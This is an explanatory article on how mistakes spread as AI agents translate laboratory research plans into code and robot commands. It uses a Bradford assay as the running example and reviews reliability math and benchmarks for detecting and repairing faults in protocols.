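# Error propagation in AI-run laboratory experiments, from written plan to code to instrument

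## The steps between a research plan and a moving instrument

An AI scientific agent is a language model, a program trained to read and write text, that plans research, calls software tools and acts on the results over many steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, describe the cycle as plan, act, observe and refine. The agent often acts inside a computer, running a simulation or analysing a dataset. In a laboratory, the same cycle depends on robots handling plastic plates and small amounts of liquid.

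In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results inform the next choice. In biology, the equipment is fairly ordinary. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such robotic platform at the Korea Institute of Machinery & Materials. It has a liquid handler, a robot that moves plates between two work areas, a gripper that loads them into a measuring instrument, and a nine-slot deck for items such as tips, reagents, a shaker, a heating plate and waste.

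A liquid handler moves measured volumes of liquid between containers, much as a technician does with a hand pipette. Its head presses onto disposable plastic tips, lowers them into a reservoir, draws up liquid, travels to the destination, pushes the liquid out and drops the tips. Each of these motions must be specified with a number. In a dilution procedure from the instrument maker Agilent for its Bravo machine, the tips draw up water 6 mm above the bottom of the reservoir and release it 2 mm above the bottom of the plate, with a "blowout" of 2 µL (millionths of a litre) to clear the tip. A technician would write almost none of this in a notebook, but the robot has only the information in its program, so a research plan must change form several times before anything moves.

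### The Bradford assay

The Bradford assay, which biologists run constantly, shows these changes of form clearly because it has few steps. It measures the total protein concentration of a liquid, without distinguishing one protein from another. The reagent is an acidic solution of a dye, Coomassie Brilliant Blue, that is reddish brown on its own and turns blue when it binds protein, so more protein gives more blue. A plate reader then shines orange light, at a wavelength of 595 nanometres, through each sample and records the absorbance, a logarithmic measure of how much light the sample blocks. At an absorbance of 1, a tenth of the light reaches the detector.

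To turn absorbance into concentration, the laboratory runs the samples alongside standards, which are solutions of a reference protein, usually bovine serum albumin (BSA), at known concentrations. It also runs a blank, with water in place of protein, to measure how much light the reagent absorbs by itself. Software subtracts the blank's reading from the others and fits a line through the standards. If the line is A = a + b·c, where A is the corrected absorbance and c the concentration, a sample's concentration is (A − a)/b. A fault in the blank or the standards therefore shifts every result on the plate.

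The assay is done in a plastic plate with 96 small wells, arranged in eight lettered rows of twelve. Choi and colleagues used the assay to compare five batches of fetal bovine serum, a supplement for growing cells. Their robot put 10 µL of distilled water, BSA standard (5 to 25 µg/mL) or diluted serum into each well, added 200 µL of reagent, shook the plate at 300 rpm for 30 seconds, waited ten minutes at room temperature and read it at 595 nm.

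In a simplified, invented layout, well A1 holds the blank, A2 to A6 hold the five standards, and A7 to A11 hold five serum samples. A working laboratory would usually fill two or three wells with each liquid and average the readings.

### One instruction at seven levels

An experiment passes through seven levels, or forms, between its purpose and its result. A translation step converts each level into the next. The table follows the instruction "add dye reagent to every occupied well" through every level.

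| Level | The experiment, or the instruction, at that level | Who or what produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Compare the total protein in five batches of serum | A person |
| Written plan | "Add dye reagent to every occupied well." | A person or a language model |
| Structured protocol | Operation: dispense. Material: Bradford reagent. Source: reservoir 1. Volume: 200 µL. Destination: wells A1 to A11 | A language model |
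| Code | A loop over the eleven wells that runs `transfer(200, reservoir_1, well)` for each | A language model or fixed rules |
| Device commands | Attach four tips; draw up; dispense into A1–A4; draw up; dispense into A5–A8; eject. Attach one tip; draw up and dispense for A9, then A10, then A11; eject | Fixed rules or the maker's software |
| Physical action | The head descends, the tips fill, and 200 µL of brown liquid runs into each well | Device driver and motors |
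| Data | Eleven absorbance readings at 595 nm, then five concentrations | Plate reader and analysis software |

The reservoir number and the line of code are illustrative. The device commands follow a pattern that Choi and colleagues give for a similar step, in which the robot dispenses an antibody solution into two groups of four wells and three single wells. One short sentence becomes 14 commands, and one that tells the robot to wash the plate four times becomes 34.

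Each row specifies something that the row above left open. The sentence gives no volume, and "occupied" is undefined until someone specifies what each well holds. On the Korean platform, a person does this by marking each well as blank, standard or sample in a separate layout editor. If the layout doesn't match the plate on the deck, the robot will fill the wrong wells even though the sentence is correct.

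Laboratories differ in how much of this work they give to a language model. Choi and colleagues limit the model's writing to one translation step, in which GPT-5 sorts the written plan into a structured protocol. One part of the protocol lists what a person must do, such as diluting samples and filling reservoirs, and the other is for the instruments. Fixed rules turn the instrument part into device commands, with no separate code level. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares those commands with the original text before the run. Fixed rules always give the same output for the same input, so a programmer can test them in advance. A language model may translate the next protocol differently, so a person or a program has to check its output each time.

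Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, hand more of these steps to AI agents. A user of their system, ProtoPilot, states a goal in ordinary language. The agents write a protocol that sets the biological logic, timing and quality controls. They expand it into a detailed procedure with workable volumes, containers and incubation conditions, adapt that procedure to the device, and then write the code, which specifies where everything goes on the deck and what goes into each well. The system can run on its own or pause at key points to ask a person to confirm that the materials are available and that the instruments can perform the planned operations.

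*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another arrangement, tried in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. A scientist or agent declares only what to mix and what to measure, and a compiler, which is conventional software, works out the calls to each device.

A device driver, software that translates between a computer and a piece of hardware, converts commands into motion. Anthropic opened a trial of a common driver format, the Model Hardware Standard, in August 2026, and builds its drivers from simple read and write commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". Such a driver can enforce a safety limit, but it has no information about whether 200 µL was the right amount of dye.

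### What a mistake can do

The mildest outcome of a mistake is that the program stops. If the code names a type of plate that is missing from the liquid handler's software library, the software raises an error before anything moves, and someone corrects the line. A stop halfway through is worse, because only some wells hold reagent, but at least the staff know there is a problem.

Other mistakes damage equipment or injure people. A wrong height can drive the pipette tips into the bottom of the plate, and a wrong position can send a robot arm into a lid. A Bradford assay can do little serious harm, but experiments that use an oven, a centrifuge or a toxic solvent can do much more. These accidents are usually easy to notice, but by then it is too late to prevent them by checking the commands.

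The hardest errors to catch are silent errors, in which a run finishes normally and yields believable numbers from the wrong experiment. Suppose, in another invented case, that a slip in the code makes the robot put 12 µL of each serum sample into its well, while each standard gets the correct 10 µL. With 200 µL of reagent added, the protein concentration in each sample well is about 19% higher than it should be. If colour rises in proportion to protein, every batch of serum will appear to contain about 19% more protein than it does. The standards will still form a clean curve, and no error message will appear.

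Published results can contain discrepancies of this kind. In Choi and colleagues' Bradford run, the second model approved the commands at the first attempt and the robot finished normally. The five serum samples gave corrected absorbances between 0.76 and 0.82, between the readings for the 10 and 15 µg/mL standards, but the reported concentrations range from 2.2 to 4.5 µg/mL. A straight line fitted to the five published standards gives 13.4 to 15.7 µg/mL, which is 11.2 µg/mL higher for every sample.

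A constant gap like that could arise if the software subtracted a blank of about 0.25 from the samples twice, or if someone copied a wrong intercept into a spreadsheet, but both explanations are guesses. The assay was meant to measure how much the batches vary. On the reported figures, the richest batch has twice the protein of the poorest, but on the recalculated figures it has 17% more. The second model had compared the commands with the instructions before the run, so its check could not catch an arithmetic error made afterwards.

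Biologists have long had to deal with such faults at the bench, with or without language models. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures first among the obstacles between plan and bench, which also include drift over time, contamination, sample mix-ups and ambiguous protocols.

### Why a laboratory run is unlike a software run

Programmers fix mistakes largely by running the code, looking at the output, changing a line and running it again. Coding agents do the same. This works well because a failed attempt usually takes a few seconds and has no lasting effects.

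Yang and colleagues borrow many of their ideas from cloud computing, but they note that many laboratory steps, unlike computing ones, are irreversible because they consume reagents or contaminate wells. Instruments also carry the effects of earlier use, and their calibration drifts, so the same code can give different results on different days. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, a proposed standard for connecting agents with instruments, add that a running instrument needs exclusive access and that some samples are irreplaceable. A biopsy from one patient, for example, may be enough for only one plate.

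Feedback from the instrument is also slow. About 350 transfers from one 96-well plate to another take an hour or more on a Tecan Evo 200 liquid handler, according to *Optimization of Robotic Liquid Handling as a Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* (2025). If an agent needs ten attempts to get a script right, they would fill a working day and use up ten plates on that machine, compared with a few minutes on a computer.

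Even when feedback arrives, it may be hard to interpret. Researchers at Genentech, the biotechnology company, used Anthropic's driver format to automate the BCA assay, another colour test for total protein. Some of their samples foamed and caused errors. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had to guide its model, Claude, to recognise these as physical failures rather than software bugs.

### From Coscientist to the laboratories of 2026

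Robots ran experiments before language models could instruct them. In a study published in 2020, a mobile robot in Liverpool carried out about 700 experiments on light-driven catalysts over eight days. Language models made it possible to start from a written sentence. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, published by Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues in *Nature* in 2023, presented an early example called Coscientist. According to Zhu and colleagues, Coscientist used GPT-4 to search the internet, look up instrument documentation, write code and send instructions to robotic equipment, which carried out palladium-catalysed cross-couplings, a common way of joining two carbon fragments. The model had to work through the manufacturer's documentation for each new instrument during the job, so the quality of that documentation limited how well it could translate a plan into instructions.

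Three years later, the operators include universities, companies and US national laboratories. Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company, builds its laboratories from wheeled carts with robotic arms and barcode scanners. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the company invited visitors from a conference in February 2026 to type in experiments in plain language, and that its machines were running dozens of experiments that afternoon. Ginkgo also connected its equipment to an OpenAI agent, which ran more than 36,000 different reactions for making proteins without living cells and cut production costs by 40% against a published benchmark. In December 2025, a $47-million Ginkgo system opened at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Models have also begun to write the records. In *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, Riddle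 (2026) quotes Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty, who described first seeing a notebook entry by the model as a "really wild moment".

Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* announced on October 16, 2026 that agents at Google now direct laboratory robots through repeated rounds of molecular design. The commands first pass through VERID, software that checks them against its up-to-date model of the bench. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Google regards the system as a research prototype. Google's scientists still review the molecular sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots. In one screen for molecules that bind the protein myoglobin, the system appeared to have found a better candidate. When the run was repeated with controls (samples with a known expected result), the molecule did not recognise myoglobin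 at all. The agent then changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

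## How a small mistake grows on its way down the chain

A Bradford assay goes through five translation steps between the stated goal and the dispensing of reagent into a well. If each step preserves the intended experiment 95% of the time, almost one run in four will go wrong somewhere.

The reason is that the probabilities multiply. Let fᵢ be the probability that step i preserves the intended experiment, given that all the earlier steps did. The probability that all n steps preserve it is then

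P = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time, and raising each step to 99% brings that to 95%. The same formula works for the actions within a plan, where the chain is usually much longer. With 40 actions at 99% each, the plan succeeds only 67% of the time. Getting that to 95% would require each action to succeed about 99.87% of the time.

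The least reliable step matters more than the others. If four steps work 99% of the time and the fifth works 80% of the time, the whole chain works 77% of the time. Making the four good steps perfect would raise that to only 80%.

Zhang and colleagues list compounding failures among the characteristic problems of autonomous research. *Mozi* (2026), a design for drug-discovery agents, describes errors that "accumulate multiplicatively" from stage to stage.

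### Where the multiplication misleads

The formula is exact if each fᵢ accounts for the earlier steps. In practice, people usually test each step separately and multiply the results, which can give a figure that is too low or too high.

Errors often cluster. If a script takes the volume for all 40 of its transfers from a single variable, and that variable has a 1% chance of being wrong, the transfers are right or wrong together. The plan then succeeds 99% of the time, rather than the 67% expected if each transfer had its own independent 1% chance of error. Clustering also makes retrying less useful, because an agent that misreads an instruction once will probably misread it again. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of repeated runs by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In 83% of cases, an agent's attempts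 at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

A later step can also repair an earlier one. If a protocol calls for 2,000 µL of reagent in a well that holds less than 400 µL, the model that writes the code may detect the error and look up the correct volume. The final experiment is then correct even though one step failed, so the product of the fᵢ underestimates the chance of success.

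The credit agents deserve for such repairs depends on the kind of error. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), a study of agents in drug-design campaigns, counts a recovery when a later action by the agent resolves an error and the intended operation finishes. It covers failed or invalid tool interactions, such as timeouts, malformed inputs and missing files, all of which the agent can observe. A protocol that uses 20 µL of reagent instead of the planned 200 µL produces no such signal, so an agent could recover from every timeout and still run the wrong assay.

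Some errors make no difference to the result. In the earlier invented case, the robot put 12 µL instead of 10 µL of each serum sample into its well, which inflated every result by about 19%. If it had also made this mistake with the standards, their colour would have deepened by the same proportion and the calibration line would have shifted along with the samples. More wells would have been wrong, but the calculated concentrations would have been right.

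*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) deliberately corrupted the written reasoning of chemistry models and counted how many correct answers became wrong. Changing the names of functional groups, the clusters of atoms that give a molecule its typical reactions, had little effect. Corrupting the partial molecular structures that models sometimes draft while reasoning overturned 11.5% of correct answers in a model called Chem-R and 34.6% in a variant, Chem-R-Faithful. Corrupting the original input did more damage, overturning between 16% and 78%. A mistake in the reasoning may or may not affect the answer, and it is hard to tell from the text whether it did.

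### When an agent builds on its own mistake

The most troublesome departure from the simple model arises because an agent keeps a running record of its instructions, reasoning and tool results, and reads it before each new action. Once a mistake enters the record, the agent may treat it as fact.

*Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an example in which the task was to predict the main product of a chemical reaction, check how the product was written down, and calculate several of its properties. A conventional agent, which generates text in order from beginning to end, predicted a wrong product and asked a tool for its properties. It then retried similar queries without rechecking the product, so the error carried into every later step. A second agent used a diffusion language model, which fills in and revises a text over several passes,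 and inserted a correction step before going on. The second agent's developers chose this example, so it shows how an error can spread but not how often this happens.

A similar case comes from the drug industry. In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, written for the trade publication PharmaVoice, Mukherjee (2026) describes an AI chemistry agent making a routine check of whether a particular molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small error and kept going. Mukherjee's concern is that a wrong answer can become the basis for the next decision and affect which tools an agent calls, what evidence it uses and what it decides. A chemist who looked up the same fact might also get it wrong but would have a chance to reconsider before starting the next piece of work, whereas an agent may take several more steps before anyone looks.

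*Mozi* gives a hypothetical example of a mistake that wastes more resources. An agent looking for a drug target chooses an isoform (one of several variants of a protein) that has nothing to do with the disease. It then spends hours of computing time searching for molecules that bind to that isoform, and the results will be useless even if the search works perfectly.

### One wrong value, many wrong actions

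In a laboratory, mistakes also multiply in number, because a single high-level instruction becomes many lower-level ones, a process called fan-out. On the Korean platform, for example, a fourfold wash becomes 34 device commands. Choi and colleagues also report that a single instruction to read the absorbance expands into 12.

In an ELISA, a test that uses antibodies to detect a particular protein, the wells must be washed to remove antibodies that have not attached to anything. Suppose a language model reads "wash four times" but writes "wash twice" in the structured protocol. The fixed rules will turn this into commands for two washes. The robot will pick up tips before drawing liquid, use the right reservoir and put the waste in the right place. The commands will be consistent with one another, but loose antibodies may remain in every well.

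It is tempting to take this sort of agreement as reassurance. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reagent volume in the structured protocol is wrong. Fixed rules then copy that volume into the commands for all eleven occupied wells. In terms of probability:

odds of an error after seeing agreement = odds before × P(agreement if wrong) / P(agreement if right)

The rules produce agreement whether the volume is right or wrong, so both probabilities on the right are 1 and the odds don't change. The chance of an error is still 5% after someone confirms that all eleven commands match, because the commands are copies of one value and count as a single piece of evidence. Agreement would be informative if two people had each used the original plan to work out the volume independently.

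The comparison is still useful for finding faults in the rules themselves. More generally, comparing two levels can expose a mistake that entered between them, but not one already in the higher level. The table shows this for four invented mistakes in the Bradford assay.

| Where the mistake enters | Example | State of the levels below | Comparison that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | The plan calls for 20 µL of reagent per well, not 200 µL | Protocol, code and commands all carry 20 µL | Plan against the reagent maker's instructions |
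| Structured protocol | The plan has 200 µL, but the protocol has 20 µL | Code and commands both carry 20 µL | Protocol against plan |
| Code | The loop stops at well A10 | No command mentions A11 | Code or commands against protocol |
| Physical action | A partly blocked tip delivers 150 µL | The plate readings are wrong, although every command is correct | Commands against a measurement of the liquid delivered |

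A check that only compares the code with the commands would therefore miss all four mistakes. The second language model in the Korean system receives the original text along with the structured protocol and the commands, so it can catch a volume that changed between the text and the commands. If the original text contained the wrong volume, however, a faithful translation would pass.

Fan-out also makes accuracy scores harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues count individual device commands as well as parameters, so leaving out the fourfold wash lowers the score far more than leaving out the reading, though each is one mistake. A single wrong volume may barely lower the score and still ruin the experiment. A score of 99% on such a scale is therefore not equivalent to an fᵢ of 99%.

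### How success falls as tasks get longer

Most of the evidence on long chains of agent actions comes from computer tasks rather than laboratories. METR's original study used 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. It measured the length of each task by the time a human needed, and estimated each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time.

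Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the results. An agent might have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has already got. Its success rate on a task of length t would then be

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. This is the product model again, with minutes in place of steps. Like a radioactive isotope, the agent has a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

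Under the half-life model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than those it completes half the time. The time horizon for 80% success is about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% success it is about one seventieth, and for 99.9% about one seven-hundredth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in those early-2025 data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is a quarter rather than a third, but close enough given the noise. Its 99% horizon under the model would be about 51 seconds. Later agents can handle much longer tasks, but their horizons for high reliability would still be the same fractions of their 50% horizons.

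Ord took the fit as a hint that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. Human success fell more slowly with task length. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would predict about 6%. People may be better at correcting themselves, but the human data also mixed people of different abilities, which can produce the same slower decline.

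In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, as in the half-life model, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every agent, clustering around 0.6, and the human figure was about 0.37. Newer agents had lower hazards throughout a task, but k had hardly changed.

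With a falling hazard, agents do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts. With k at 0.6, doubling the length of a task that an agent completes half the time lowers its success rate to 35%, rather than 25%. But more of the failures come early, so agents do worse on short tasks than the model predicts. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the 99% horizon drops from 51 seconds to about 3 seconds. METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", which is a problem for laboratories because they need to know about that part of the curve.

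### What the curves cannot show

By November 2026 the claim of a falling hazard was in doubt. Zhao showed that a curve of success against task length can't establish how the hazard changes within a task, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

The hazard, or chance of failing in each hour, can seem to fall over time even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average success rate is 60% for one-hour tasks and 45% for two-hour tasks (the average of 81% and 9%). If every task had the same constant hazard, the two-hour rate would be 36%, so the hazard seems to fall in the second hour. This happens because most attempts at hard tasks have failed by then, and the remaining attempts are mostly on easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

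Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the two explanations, because differences in difficulty make attempts at one task tend to agree. Zhao reanalysed METR's data in this way and found no sign of a falling hazard. The hazard seemed to rise for all five of the strongest agents in the older data release, and for three of the five that the same analysis could cover in the newer one. The result was weaker under some other choices of data. For instance, it disappeared for all ten of the strongest agents in the newer release when the analysis used only the tasks that METR had timed using people.

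Even this reading depends on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Anyone who measures fᵢ on a short protocol and uses it in the product model for a long one makes a similar assumption.

Zhao tested it with chains of arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it had to multiply the previous result by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. Each 24-step problem was identical to the first half of a 48-step problem, so any difference in the model's results on those 24 steps had to come from the longer task.

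The assumption failed, because both models tested made mistakes on the same early steps more often when the task was longer. In the first experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when it continued to step 48, though the arithmetic in those 24 steps was the same. In a repeat with new problems and different settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short task and 13.4% in the long one. The success rate of a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps.

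For Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists, even though they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text) to the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half. Accuracy also fell slightly, by 3.6 percentage points, when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B sums that didn't depend on one another, so inherited errors can't explain that part of the decline.

In the first experiment, the success rate over all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points below the square of the success rate over the first 24, which is the rate expected if both halves were equally risky. For at least some of the problems, the second half was therefore riskier than the first, so the chance of failure at each step was neither constant nor falling.

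These were arithmetic problems for two fairly small models without tools, so the size of the effect in a laboratory agent could be quite different. But a model working from a map of a 96-well plate also has to find the right entry in a list again and again. A translation step that works 99% of the time on an eleven-well Bradford assay may fail more often on a full plate, even if each instruction is just as simple.

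The experiments also suggest a remedy. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result for step 24 and presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate for each block of six steps was 1.4% to 4.6%, about the same as in a short task. It isn't clear whether the shorter lists or the absence of the earlier reasoning made the difference. *Mozi* proposes a similar approach for drug discovery. It divides the work into stages and requires each result to pass a quality check before the next stage begins. In a laboratory, a person or program could check the structured protocol and then give it to the code-writing model without the conversation that produced it. The check is essential because a model given a wrong protocol without that conversation has even less chance of finding the mistake.

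## Ambiguity and mistakes in the written plan

The written plan can be checked only against the goal, which in the Bradford run contains no volumes, wavelengths or waiting times. A person or a program therefore has to judge whether the plan makes sense before a model translates it into code. This is harder than proofreading, because even a good plan leaves out much of what a robot needs.

### What scientists leave out

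Scientists write protocols for other scientists, who fill in the gaps from experience. *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs* (Shi, Meng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes known unknowns, which are gaps a reader can see, from unknown unknowns, which are gaps a reader may miss. "Dry the purified product at room temperature" contains a known unknown. A chemist takes room temperature to mean 20 to 25 °C, and a programmer can at least see that the machine needs a number. "Centrifuge the sample after adding the enzyme" contains unknown unknowns, because it omits the speed and duration and nothing in the sentence shows that they are missing.

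Other information is spread across several steps. If one step adds 35 mL of water to a flask and the next adds 25 mL, the flask must hold at least 60 mL, although neither step mentions its size. A person works this out by imagining the experiment, but software has to add up the volumes.

The written protocol for a Bradford assay has all these kinds of gaps. "Incubate at room temperature" implies that someone took the reagent out of the refrigerator early enough for it to warm up. "Mix" means mix without making bubbles, which would scatter the plate reader's light. An experienced technician does both without thinking and might not mention either when writing the protocol.

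The best evidence on how much published methods omit comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team couldn't write a complete protocol for any of the experiments from the paper and its supplementary material without asking the original authors for details. About half the experiments needed moderate, strong or extreme clarification. Even for one that needed few clarifications, the paper omitted the reagents' catalogue numbers and the cell density at a key step. In one of the worst cases, the paper didn't give the number of cells to inject into each mouse.

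The project eventually completed 50 experiments. The obstacles included missing details, cost, unavailable materials and model systems that behaved unexpectedly. Even with full, peer-reviewed protocols, 51 of the 76 experiments that the team started needed changes once work began. In one, the researchers followed the original timing for imaging tumours in mice and detected no signal. Nobody could have found this problem by reading the protocol more carefully, and the researchers had to run a pilot study to find a timing that worked.

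Some bench knowledge is never written down. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test of such knowledge called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that don't appear online. For each protocol, they wrote three questions that introduced a realistic mistake, such as a poor technique for breaking up a sample, and described the failed result. Twelve other experts with PhDs took the test, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. All the models that OpenAI tested scored lower. Those models are now more than a year old, but the low human score suggests that the text alone often doesn't contain enough information to work out what went wrong, which may limit better models too.

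Plans that language models write can have even larger gaps. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models often produced incomplete or inconsistent protocols. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models the key information from existing protocols and asked them to write the full procedure. The best model reproduced about 43% of the necessary steps. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

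### Four kinds of fault

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults in written protocols into four types. For each type, the table gives one example from the paper and an invented one from the Bradford assay.

| Fault | Example from Li and colleagues | Invented Bradford example | Result if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or reagent | Incubate at 4 °C instead of 37 °C | Read the plate at 495 nm instead of 595 nm | The reader measures mostly the brown, unbound dye |
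| Missing step | No step to stop the labelling reaction before washing the cells | No step to dilute the serum | The samples contain far more protein than the strongest standard |
| Contradiction between distant steps | Prepare one number of samples, then use reagents for another | Step 2 makes standards of 5 to 25 µg/mL, but step 9 fits the line to 10 to 50 µg/mL | Every reported concentration is twice the true one |
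| Ambiguous instruction | "Add an appropriate amount of buffer" instead of 500 µL | "Dilute the serum appropriately" | The robot uses a dilution that the researcher never chose |

If the plan omits the dilution but a later step mentions "diluted serum", a careful reader can tell that something is missing. The contradictory standards are harder to catch because steps 2 and 9 each look reasonable alone. The run won't expose the mistake either, since the line through the standards is equally straight whether they are labelled 10 to 50 or 5 to 25.

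### How well models find and repair the faults

Li and colleagues built a benchmark around these four types. They took validated biology protocols, including some from SciRecipe, a collection of more than 12,000 that Sun and colleagues assembled, and introduced a single fault into each. This gave them 2,000 test protocols, 500 for each type of fault. They added 259 protocols by student teams in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. These already contained faults, which experts found and corrected.

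The benchmark has two measures. Classification accuracy is the share of protocols for which a system names the right type of fault. With four types, random guessing would score 25%. The repair score compares the corrected protocol with a reference correction. A repair gets 2 points if it fully resolves the fault, 1 if it is partly right, and 0 if it leaves the fault in place or introduces a serious new one. Li and colleagues convert the average to a scale of 0 to 100. A score of 35 could therefore mean that 35% of the repairs were complete and the rest scored 0, or that 70% were partly right and none were complete.

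The next table shows the results on the 2,000 altered protocols. The best direct model, meaning the best of seven language models working without any added system, was GPT-5.6 Sol for missing steps and ambiguity and Claude Opus 5 for the other two types.

| Fault | Best direct model: type identified | Best direct model: repair score | LabCompiler with memory: type identified | LabCompiler with memory: repair score |
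|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or reagent | 79.4% | 61.2 | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Missing step | 79.6% | 39.0 | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Contradiction | 54.4% | 56.2 | 66.8% | 72.4 |
| Ambiguity | 48.2% | 26.8 | 64.2% | 35.3 |

Ambiguity was the hardest fault both to identify and to repair. The other rows show that identifying a fault and repairing it are separate skills. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised four-fifths of the missing steps but scored only 39 for restoring them. Claude Opus 5 named the fault correctly in only 54% of the contradictory protocols, yet its repair score was 56. (A system can fix a fault and still put it in the wrong category.)

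A likely explanation is that a plan with a contradiction usually still contains the right answer. If step 2 has the correct concentrations, a model can copy them into step 9. If the plan gives a wrong wavelength, such as 495 nm, and doesn't mention it again, the model may still be able to correct it to 595 nm based on other Bradford protocols. When someone has deleted a step or a number, there may be nothing to copy, and general knowledge may allow several answers.

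LabCompiler's results fit this explanation. Its memory holds lessons from 400 other protocols with known corrections, 100 for each type of fault. Adding the memory raised its accuracy at identifying ambiguity from 49.6% to 64.2%, but its score for repairing ambiguous instructions rose only from 30.6 to 35.3.

Across all four types, LabCompiler with memory averaged 77.6% for identification and 54.0 for repair. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the language model inside it, averaged 50.8% and 35.9 when working alone, so the surrounding system made a large difference. Without the memory, LabCompiler scored 46.9 for repair, almost the same as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol. On the student protocols, LabCompiler with memory identified 76.8% of the faults and scored 55.5 for repair, which is encouraging because the memory contained no iGEM protocols. But the experts had kept only student protocols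 with a clear main fault and a correction they could defend, which excluded the most confusing plans.

The identification results don't depend on judges, but two language models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, graded the repairs, and Gemini-3.1-Pro was also one of the models under test. To check the grading, biologists rescored 30% of the responses without knowing which system had written them. Across all the tasks the two models graded, including this one, the biologists' average scores were within two points of the models'. This is good evidence that the averages are reliable, though the models could still have been too generous with some repairs and too harsh with others.

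Nobody ran the repaired protocols in a laboratory, so a high score means that the repairs agree with a reference text, not that the experiments would work. Every test protocol also had exactly one main fault, whereas a real plan may have several or none. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a system would "repair" a correct plan.

For BioProBench, Liu and colleagues asked ten models whether a protocol contained an error. About half of the test items did, so guessing would have scored about 50%, and the models scored 56% to 65%. Most of them missed more errors than they caught. GPT-4 Turbo flagged only 16% of the errors, although 80% of its warnings were correct. Some models reported errors far more often when asked to reason first. Prompted this way, QwQ-32B caught 89% of the errors, but about four in ten of its warnings were false. A laboratory that used it to screen protocols would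 have to review many that were sound.

The models' explanations were worse than their verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest for giving a reason that matched the real error, at only 45%. A researcher given the wrong reason might look for the fault in the wrong place.

Finding an error is easier when the experiment has already failed and someone can describe the result. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this kind, ProtocolQA2. For each of its 125 tasks, biologists planted an error in a protocol that would clearly spoil the experiment, such as a changed incubation temperature. The model reads the protocol and a description of the bad result, and must name the one error responsible. On Edison Scientific's *ProtocolQA2* leaderboard, with runs from January to March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro ranks first with 61.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 58.4%, both using tools.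 GPT-5.2 scored 41.6% there and 44.7% in the UK AI Security Institute's *LABBench2*, a separate run of the benchmark. The difference is within the margin of error.
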